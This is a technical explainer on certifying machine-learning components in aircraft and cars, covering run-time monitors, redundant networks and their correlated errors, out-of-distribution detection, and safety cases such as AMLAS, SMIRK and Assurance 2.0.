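Aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM F3269, which describes how to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions by run-time assurance. Suppose a learned controller steers a delivery drone that must stay inside a fenced area. Run-time assurance adds three parts and works as follows:

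1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "fly north at 10 metres per second".
2. A monitor reads the drone's position and speed from trusted sensors and calculates whether the drone could still stop before the fence.
3. A switch passes the command on if the drone could stop, and otherwise hands control to a fallback.
4. The fallback brakes until the drone hovers.

If the drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared, the switch takes 0.2 seconds to act and the position may be wrong by 3 metres, the fallback must take over when the distance to the fence falls to

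v²/8 + 0.2v + 3

where v is the speed towards the fence. At 10 metres per second this is 17.5 metres. (A real design would also allow for the drone speeding up during the delay.) The formula does not mention the network. If the sensors and brakes work as specified, the drone stays inside the fence even if someone replaces every weight with a random number.

Code-level evidence is useful for the monitor. A reviewer can compare the monitor's few lines of code with the physics of braking. A requirement specifies the threshold, so a tester can try 17 and 18 metres, and structural coverage can expose a branch that no requirement calls for. Limiting the monitor's size keeps it simple enough for such a review.

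The idea is older than its use with neural networks. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, which runs a high-performance controller alongside a simpler, well-assured one. Engineers determine the states from which the simple controller can always recover, and the system switches to that controller at the edge of this region. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

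A monitor can also intervene too readily. The fallbacks in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bring the vehicle to a stop and never return control, so one false alarm ends the flight. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), developers must assure the monitor, switch and fallback to a higher level than the learned function. If they place the monitor inside the learned function's boundary, they have to assure that whole function to the monitor's level, so the monitor no longer reduces the assurance the function needs.

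### Reading signs on a taxiway

The most detailed worked case in aviation is a hypothetical system that reads airport signs through a camera while an aircraft taxis. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe three versions. The first reads signs aloud to the pilot and needs DAL D. The second warns the crew at a "do not enter" sign and brakes if they don't react, which needs DAL C. The third steers an aircraft without a pilot and needs DAL B or A.

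The team built the first version with YOLOv2, a compact object-detection network. They used 500 labelled flight-simulator images from four airports, with 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing, and added about 50 real frames from taxiing videos on YouTube. The requirement was at least 95% precision, and the network scored above 99% on the combined test images. The team defined precision as the share of real signs that the network detects, which most researchers call recall, so the score does not count false alarms.

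The evidence for the 99% figure is weak. Even a perfect score on 50 independent real images would rule out only miss rates above 6%. When the network did worse on the synthetic test images than on the validation images, the team studied the failures, improved the data and tested again, so the final score is probably too favourable.

The argument for DAL D came from the team's earlier analysis, in which Dmitriev and colleagues treated the trained network as the software's low-level requirements. The argument works because the objectives that a network cannot meet do not apply at Level D. At that level, DO-178C sets no objectives for developing low-level requirements, tracing them to high-level ones or testing the code against them, and none for source code or structural coverage. That left 11 development and verification objectives. The team set three aside because they matched ordinary software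 practice or did not apply to a single network. It treated the written requirements and the training images together as high-level requirements, had colleagues review both, and tested the network against them.

At DAL C, 23 more objectives apply. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, added a second network and a conventional monitor:

| | First network | Second network |
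|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, one stage, 19 layers in its main part | Faster R-CNN, two stages, 50 layers in its main part |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements also call for different hardware. The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks detect the same kind of sign in roughly the same place, and otherwise marks the output as invalid. The team argues that this arrangement allows the system as a whole to meet DAL C while each network needs only DAL D.

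The team reports that it met 14 of the 23 objectives directly and covered four by testing the network instead of the executable code. It counts the other five as justified by the architecture, although it lists that reason for only four. One of these is statement coverage, which the team considered unrepresentative for a network. It offered the second network and the monitor instead.

Whether this trade-off is justified depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, which the team did not report. It measured how closely their answers agree by dividing the area where the two outlines of a sign overlap by the total area they cover. The average was 0.66. The monitor accepts anything above 0.32, a limit the team chose to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Two outlines of equal size still pass if one is shifted sideways by half its width. If both networks miss a sign,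 their outputs agree, so the monitor does not detect the error. The two sets of images came from different simulators but had to meet the same list of data requirements, so a condition missing from that list could be missing from both.

### Splitting an ASIL

ISO 26262 has a comparable rule, ASIL decomposition. If two sufficiently independent parts can each satisfy a safety requirement alone, developers may split the requirement's ASIL between them. If A to D count as one to four and ordinary quality management counts as zero, the two levels must add up to the original. ASIL D can therefore become B and B, C and A, or D and ordinary quality management.

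A steering limiter is a favorable example of the last of these splits. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's approach, considers a system that keeps a car in its lane while the driver supervises. The driver could not control a violent swerve, so preventing one is an ASIL D requirement. A limiter that caps the steering force can meet that requirement without a camera. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain, so the perception software may need no ASIL. Its developers could instead use road tests to show that it fails to keep the car in its lane at most once in, say, 1,000 hours.

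The same framework explains why this no longer works at level 3, where the driver is allowed to look away. Nobody is then ready to correct a gentle drift, so the perception components must meet the safety requirements without relying on the driver.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a learned component responsible for an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor and a verified safe state. Software generates the monitor from a formal specification, and the paper suggests ASIL B for it. Under the addition rule, the network would still have to meet ASIL B, and ISO/PAS 8800 has no table of methods for doing so. The network would need no ASIL only if the monitor met ASIL D.

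Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, apply decomposition inside a single large model. Separate branches turn camera images, lidar data and other inputs into lists of numbers in a common format, and a transformer combines them. If the camera fails, the other branches should still supply enough information for the car to keep driving. Kirchner and colleagues compare this combining step to the voting between separate channels in a conventional safety design.

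The comparison to a voter is weak. A voter is a small program that an engineer can check, but here a learned network combines the inputs, and an error in it affects all of them at once. The implementation outlined in the paper first projects the lidar data onto the camera's view and then processes both with one network, so the branches are hardly separate. The paper contains no experiments and leaves verifying independence to future work.

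### One in a million, or one in 4,000

All these arrangements with two networks rest on the same arithmetic. If each of two detectors misses one object in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same object 0.001 × 0.001 = one time in a million. If the errors have a correlation ρ, then

probability that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each detector. For small p, ρ is roughly the chance that the second detector also misses an object that the first has missed.

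| Correlation | Objects that both miss, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 251 |
| 0.6 | 600 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which most people would call negligible, makes the pair 11 times worse than the simple multiplication suggests.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test …?*, measured the correlation between the errors of two small networks, using pairs that classify handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 photographs. It was between 0.71 and 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images, and between 0.57 and 0.66 when they learned from separate ones. Changing the network's design or starting weights made hardly any difference. Five letter-reading networks, each about 91% accurate, were all wrong at once on about 4% of the images. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened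 on fewer than ten images in a million.

Penalising shared errors during training could push the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy then fell from over 91% to about 72%. Different inputs helped more, with an average correlation of about 0.25 when each network saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle.

Lower error correlations are possible. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024), classifiers that used separate data and separate features had error covariances of about 0.01. Identical classifiers that are right 60% of the time would have a covariance of 0.24, so 0.01 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.04. At that correlation, the two detectors would still share about 41 misses per million, compared with one if their errors were independent.

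Larger detectors show the same pattern. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran several detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. One detector was wrong in 19.4% of cases. It and a second detector were both wrong in 9.6%, compared with at most 3.4% if their errors had been independent. With five detectors the share fell to 4.4%. Two versions of the YOLO network shared errors in 15.6% of cases, compared with 7.1% for the best pair of unrelated designs.

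These percentages apply only if the system always picks the correct detector. In practice, it needs a voting rule. One detector alone scored 0.522 on a standard detection measure, and requiring all five to agree lowered the score to 0.410. Accepting a detection from any of them reduces misses but lets through every detector's false alarms, which could make a car brake without cause.

### Programs that fail together

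Conventional software has the same problem. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification for a missile-defence system. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the experiment. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

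Six of the programs never failed, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The students had also named much the same parts of the problem as the hardest, so working separately does not always keep people from having trouble in the same places.

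Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Two or more of the 48 programs that passed the same kind of entry test failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

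Voting still reduced failures about threefold. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three with a majority vote failed on 131. If the programs' errors had been independent, the group's average would have been below one, a reduction of several hundredfold.

Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving two networks are nearly independent takes almost as much data as testing the pair directly. To benefit fully from two detectors that each have a miss rate of one in 1,000, developers need a correlation of about 0.001 or less. Demonstrating that takes about 2.7 million test objects, while testing the pair directly for one miss in a million takes three million. Butler and Finelli had reached the same conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

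### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor estimates whether the network is likely to be reliable on a given input, rather than checking its answer. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes two methods. One raises an alert when the inputs and outputs in service drift too far from those in training. The other records which combinations of neurons were active during training and reports any new combination. A simpler monitor rejects answers to which the network assigns low confidence.

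Such monitors can miss many unfamiliar inputs. In 2018 Shiyu Liang and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs from a different collection. A monitor based on the network's confidence, set to accept 95% of familiar images, also accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones. Their improved method reduced this to 4.3%. Rejecting 5% of familiar images is also a serious drawback, because at 30 frames a second it means an average of three false alarms every two seconds. Photographs from another collection are also easier to detect than, say, a familiar road in slightly thicker fog.

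A network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar-looking one. Like neuron coverage, a monitor that watches neurons cannot flag a pedestrian whom the network treats as empty road. A confidence threshold similarly misses confident mistakes, which are also the ones that a second, similar network is least likely to catch. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted images by how sure two networks were of their answers, the correlation between the networks' errors was between 0.23 and 0.45 among the least certain images and close to 1 among the most certain.

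Developers can measure conditions outside the network instead of relying on its internals. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They start with a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace which measurable conditions contribute to it, including light, fog, rain and speed. A probability model combines current readings of these conditions with evidence about the data and the network to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly.

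They also used simulations to refine the limits of the operational design domain into readable rules. Two of the rules contradict each other. At 60 km/h in dry weather, for some combinations of light and visibility, one rule places the car outside its domain and the other places it inside. A reviewer can find the contradiction by reading a dozen lines, which is the advantage of keeping such limits outside the network.

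### When there is no simple check

The drone's monitor works because "inside the fence" has an exact definition that ordinary sensors can test, but "no pedestrian ahead" has no such definition. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* notes that a run-time monitor needs a specification that developers can implement correctly, and that they lack one for perception. A monitor that could always tell whether the network had missed a pedestrian would be a better pedestrian detector, and would need the same evidence as the network.

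Testing a monitor can take as much data as testing the whole system. Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and its developers want to claim that a monitor catches 99% of those misses, leaving one in 100,000. By the rule of three, they need to see the monitor catch 300 misses in a row. Collecting 300 misses takes about 300,000 pedestrians, the same number needed to test the whole system for one miss in 100,000. The steering limiter avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for every command the network could give, so nobody has to estimate how many of the network's errors it will catch.

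A monitor that uses a different sensor can have an easier task. Lidar can detect something solid in the way without recognising it as a pedestrian. In an example from BMW's framework, a car brakes if at least two of its camera, lidar and radar detect a person. In 1,000 encounters, they miss none, one and two people respectively. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that at least two miss the same person is 1.1 in 100,000. Supporting that estimate would otherwise take about 100,000 encounters.

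For a first analysis, the framework assumes that sensor errors are independent. If each pair of sensors instead has a correlation of 0.25, the value Gottschalk and colleagues found for different views of a digit, the chance of failure rises to between 70 and 140 in 100,000, and the vote is about as reliable as the best single sensor. Camera, lidar and radar work on different physical principles, so their errors may be less correlated than that, but heavy rain or spray can affect more than one of them.

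The monitor can also check whether detections are physically plausible. If a detector places a pedestrian 20 metres further away from one frame to the next, at 30 frames a second, the pedestrian would have to be moving at over 2,000 km/h. A short conventional program can reject that result, and can also flag a pedestrian who vanishes from the middle of an empty road. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls such programs behaviour monitors. They catch erratic errors, but they miss a pedestrian the network never detects, because they have no detections to compare.

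Developers can also narrow the network's task. BMW's first level 3 system drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 17 metres to stop from that speed and 82 metres from 130 km/h, so the network does not have to detect obstacles nearly as far ahead. Pedestrians and crossing traffic are rare on motorways, and a conventional program can check the speed and, with a map, the type of road. The restriction also makes the fallback safer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests slowing down and stopping if every sensor fails, which is much less dangerous in a queue of slow cars than on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind.

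## How can a safety case combine this evidence?

A carmaker that uses a neural network to process camera images might have test results, a proof about a small controller, a review of the inference code and a monitor built as ordinary software. None of these alone shows that the car is acceptably safe. A safety case, which UL 4600 requires, has to explain how together they support that conclusion.

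### A small argument

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, supports a claim. Most arguments also rely on assumptions that the safety case does not prove.

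Engineers often draw these parts as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which calls a claim a goal and records the strategy for dividing it. In plain text, a small tree might look like this:

```
Claim 1: The car stops in time for pedestrians in its path.
  Context: city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h
  Strategy: follow the signal from the camera to the brakes

    Claim 2: The network detects at least 99.9% of pedestrians
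             before they are within 40 metres.
      Evidence: 3,000 independent encounters without a miss
      Assumption: these encounters resemble those in service

    Claim 3: The inference code computes the network's output correctly.
      Evidence: code review, full MC/DC, comparison with a reference version

    Claim 4: The car brakes whenever the network reports a pedestrian.
      Evidence: requirements-based tests of the braking software
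```

Full MC/DC is useful evidence for claim 3 but would be worthless for claim 2, because almost any set of weights allows the same score.

A reader can also look for missing claims, such as a claim that 40 metres is enough to stop. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres from 50 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. From 100 km/h it needs 48 metres, so if the manufacturer raised the speed limit, the car could hit someone even if claims 2 to 4 were all true. If the manufacturer started selling the car in a snowier country, the assumption under claim 2 would fail, and the 3,000 encounters would no longer support that claim.

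### AMLAS, from requirements to deployment

Researchers at the University of York have written templates for arguments about learned components. Their *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which ends with a written argument.

| Stage | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
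| 1. Scope | Decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the component | Identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Recognise a person in any pose, with an outline at most 10% too large |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check separate datasets for development, internal tests and verification | Include every time of day at which the car will drive |
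| 4. Learning | Train and compare models, and record the reasons for each decision | Explain the choice of detection threshold |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data that played no part in its development | Try rare combinations, such as fog and ice with an oncoming car in the wrong lane |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model in the system, test it in realistic scenarios and log its errors | Check that the car brakes, as well as that the network detects |

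The developers may have to repeat earlier stages. If the network fails in bright sunlight, for instance, they may need more images from those conditions.

Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to look for realistic ways to break the model and to hide those data from the developers. Otherwise, developers could add a known failure to the training set and get the model to handle that case without fixing similar ones.

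AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. Its top-level template includes the assumption that engineers have assigned the right requirements to the component, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to support that assumption. A team can therefore follow all six stages and still work to a safety target that is too low.

### SMIRK: a complete published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published an AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, along with its code and data. It came from the same series of Swedish projects as the ISO 26262 workshops. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the team warns against using it in a real vehicle.

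A simulated radar detects objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a network with about 7.5 million weights checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a few conventional rules check whether the detection is physically plausible. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

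The team identified two hazards: failing to detect a pedestrian and braking for something else (ghost braking). It judged that a driver could usually brake for a missed pedestrian but could do almost nothing about ghost braking. The operational design domain is deliberately small. The car drives on a rural road on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line.

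The team used eight pedestrian figures from the simulator's catalogue. It developed the network with three, used two for internal tests and kept three for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network then tested it on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
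| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row is lower than the low miss rates might suggest because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian.

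Without the anomaly detector, the component would have failed the limit on false detections. The anomaly detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the misses from 210 to 2,972. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of the five-image sequences would contain two or more. The measured share was 2.3%, so misses tend to come in runs, which are more dangerous than isolated misses.

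That 2.3% also exceeds the limit. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to contain more than one miss, but Borg and colleagues evaluated the results against a limit of 3% and recorded a pass.

### Who the anomaly detector rejected

The team also reported results for subgroups. The miss rates below include images taken at all distances.

| Pedestrian | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
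|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Male construction worker | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Anyone at the edge of the image | 16% | 22% |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply. Within 80 metres, the complete component missed the child in only 0.6% of images.

The construction worker accounts for about 92% of the misses that the anomaly detector added, and all the added misses were within 50 metres. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It rejects any picture that it rebuilds badly, and it probably rejected the construction worker because it was trained on three figures in ordinary clothes, not work clothes. The team's log of known errors covers pedestrians at the edge of the image, distant children and the detector's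 unreliability at close range, but not the construction worker.

Once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK also treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. A single false rejection could therefore prevent the car from braking at all.

This did not happen in the complete system. The team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios that covered every pair of conditions, such as distance and walking speed, and ran each again with small random changes. SMIRK braked in every run, including those with the construction worker. In the original 25 scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. SMIRK never braked for the cubes, cones, spheres and pyramids in 13 other scenarios. Fifty runs with pedestrians are too few to rule out a miss rate of 5%.

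### What replaced the code-level evidence

SMIRK's safety case contains claims that engineers would also make about ordinary braking software. The table compares the usual code-level evidence with what SMIRK's developers used.

| Claim | In an ordinary program | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are right | None, because people review the requirements | A hazard workshop and a formal inspection |
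| The component covers every required case | Traces from requirements to code, and structural coverage | Traces from requirements to data, and counts of distances, positions and figures |
| The design is sound | Design review, and limits on size and complexity | A log of training decisions, and internal test results |
| It recognises pedestrians | Code review, and unit tests with MC/DC | Independent tests on unseen figures, with results by subgroup |
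| It does nothing unwanted | Structural coverage that exposes code nobody asked for | An anomaly detector, and tests with other objects |
| The conventional code works | Code review, unit tests and coverage | Unit tests, and measured running times |

Code-level evidence remains suitable for the last row. The row about unwanted behaviour loses the most assurance. Five simple shapes, including the cylinder used in training, give little idea of what else the network might classify as a pedestrian, as the team acknowledges. Simulated scenes contain only what someone puts in them, so they vary far less than real roads.

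Borg and colleagues state other limitations: all the pedestrians have the same radar signature, the anomaly detector does not work within 10 metres, and a real vehicle would need a language better suited to safety than Python. They argue that SMIRK's learned component is safe within its operational design domain, but the results support a narrower conclusion because the complete component exceeded the written limit on repeated misses.

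### Recording reasons for doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 to make people look for such problems. It requires the writers of a safety case to record defeaters, which are reasons a claim or an argument might be wrong. A defeater for SMIRK would be "The anomaly detector rejects pedestrians in unfamiliar clothes." The developers would have to disprove it, change the system or the claim, or openly accept the remaining risk. They would probably start by testing the detector on pedestrians in more kinds of clothing.

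Assurance 2.0 also limits arguments to five kinds of step. For a pedestrian detector, they could be:

- concretion, which makes "detects pedestrians" precise by adding a distance and a percentage
- substitution, which replaces a claim about real roads with one about a simulator
- decomposition, which divides a claim into narrower ones
- calculation, which derives a limit on the miss rate from the number of tests
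- evidence incorporation, which connects a claim to a test record

Each step in the argument needs a side claim to justify it. Substituting simulated images for real ones, for example, might need the side claim that the network responds to both in the same way. Without support for that side claim, the simulator results do not support the claim about real roads.

The method also draws on confirmation theory, which compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One measure is

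support = log [P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)]

Full branch coverage of the 13-line digit reader is about equally likely whether its weights are trained or random, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and coverage gives almost no support to the claim that the network is well trained. An accuracy of 99.5% on independent test images strongly supports that claim, because it is likely for a well-trained network and practically impossible for a random one.

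In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) apply Assurance 2.0 to cars that use end-to-end AI. One of the researchers works for Wayve, which develops such systems. The researchers divide the argument into three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and post-deployment) and break each phase into steps. At every step they consider six factors borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment.

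This suits an end-to-end network, which has no separate lane detector or path planner with its own requirement. The framework is meant to produce a complete set of safety arguments, but a list of categories cannot guarantee that. A team that sees "Environment" on the list may consider the road, but it still has to identify specific hazards, such as a construction worker standing on the road.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

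The FAA's three Overarching Properties are intent, correctness and innocuity (no unacceptable harm from anything beyond the defined behaviour). In a report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply them to a hypothetical system whose failure could be catastrophic.

After an aircraft touches down, three cameras send images to three units, each with a neural network. The networks estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system then combines their estimates to steer the aircraft.

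To argue for intent, developers must show that the requirements are complete and that the training data suit the expected conditions. For correctness, they test the network on data kept separate from development. Innocuity is harder to argue because nobody can trace individual parts of a network to requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore ask developers to identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard, including by giving an ordinary wrong answer. A requirement must then address each one, either in the component or in the system that uses its output.

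The example flight management system announces a failure if all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check does not detect an error that all three units share. The example network's squared error was four to six times as large at night as in other conditions. If all three units used that network, they could all be wrong in the same direction, agree with each other and raise no alarm.

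Paul and colleagues conclude that no part of a component can cause unacceptable harm once requirements deal with every identified failure. That follows only if the developers have identified every failure, which they concede in a footnote is hard to prove for real-world systems. Their report also leaves open how to measure a network's failure probability and how to test whether a dataset is representative. It shows what an applicant would have to argue for a DAL A network, but the evidence for that argument does not yet exist.

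### Trial and error, and changing systems

Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to specify and check, because the program learns from rewards for its own actions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS by replacing the three datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. A simulator has to meet AMLAS's data requirements, such as accuracy and completeness.

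Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.

| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random verification trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches its goal in at least 60% of trips | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
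| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of trips | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both sets of random trials, but targeted trials that started it near the obstacle revealed a weakness that the averages had hidden. It failed two requirements in those trials, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the planning stage.

The passes are weaker evidence than they appear. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of 57%. The requirement also limits the number of steps in unsafe zones on every trip, but the researchers compared that limit with an average. Even if the average were 15 steps, some trips could spend far more than 20 steps in those zones.

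Lee and colleagues' January 2026 proposal covers a wider range of AI systems, including chatbots and agents. Developers often discover what such systems can do only after training, may have no correct answers to test against, and may depend on another company's model that changes without notice. A safety case written once before release would soon be out of date.

The proposal sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and provides templates for combining them. A comparative argument, for example, might show that a system is no more dangerous than the one it replaces. Evidence can come from experiments, experts, formal methods or use in the field. A common vocabulary makes two safety cases easier to compare, but it does not establish how strong the evidence is.

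### Do safety cases make systems safer?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a conventional aircraft, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the UK Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

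The Nimrod Review found that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". BAE Systems handed over its part of the work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified.

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2011 that the method itself encourages this mistake. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence of safety and tend to overlook evidence against it. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also noted that most publications on safety cases explained how to write them or gave opinions about them, without testing whether they worked.

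Chen and colleagues support Assurance 2.0 but acknowledge that confirmation bias remains a problem. They add that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. A defeater helps only if someone thinks of it and has the authority to delay a release.

Assigning a confidence level to each claim does not solve the problem either. Suppose an argument needs three claims to be true, and an assessor has 95% confidence in each. Confidence in all three together could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how the doubts are related. With 20 claims, the range is from 0% to 95%. If the doubts are independent, confidence in all 20 is about 36%, but they may not be independent, because the same gap in the test data may affect several claims.

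Researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of these proposals by altering the proposers' own examples, and found that all 12 could produce implausible results. They concluded that such calculations need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this criticism. They reply that before estimating probabilities, assessors should decide whether the argument is logically sound and whether anyone has an unanswered reason for doubt. This order prevents a high probability from hiding a flawed argument, but people still have to judge when they have looked hard enough for doubts.

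Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and written by people who know the system. Defenders of safety cases can also point out that no experiment has shown how much safety each objective of DO-178C adds. A long record in conventional aircraft software does support that standard, but learned components have no such record under any standard, so the case for keeping to an established list of techniques is weaker for them.

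SMIRK gives some support to both sides. Its developers set out to demonstrate a complete safety case, yet accepted a result that exceeded their own written limit. But they also published their requirements and the results for each subgroup, so an outsider can find the discrepancy and see how often the anomaly detector rejected the construction worker.
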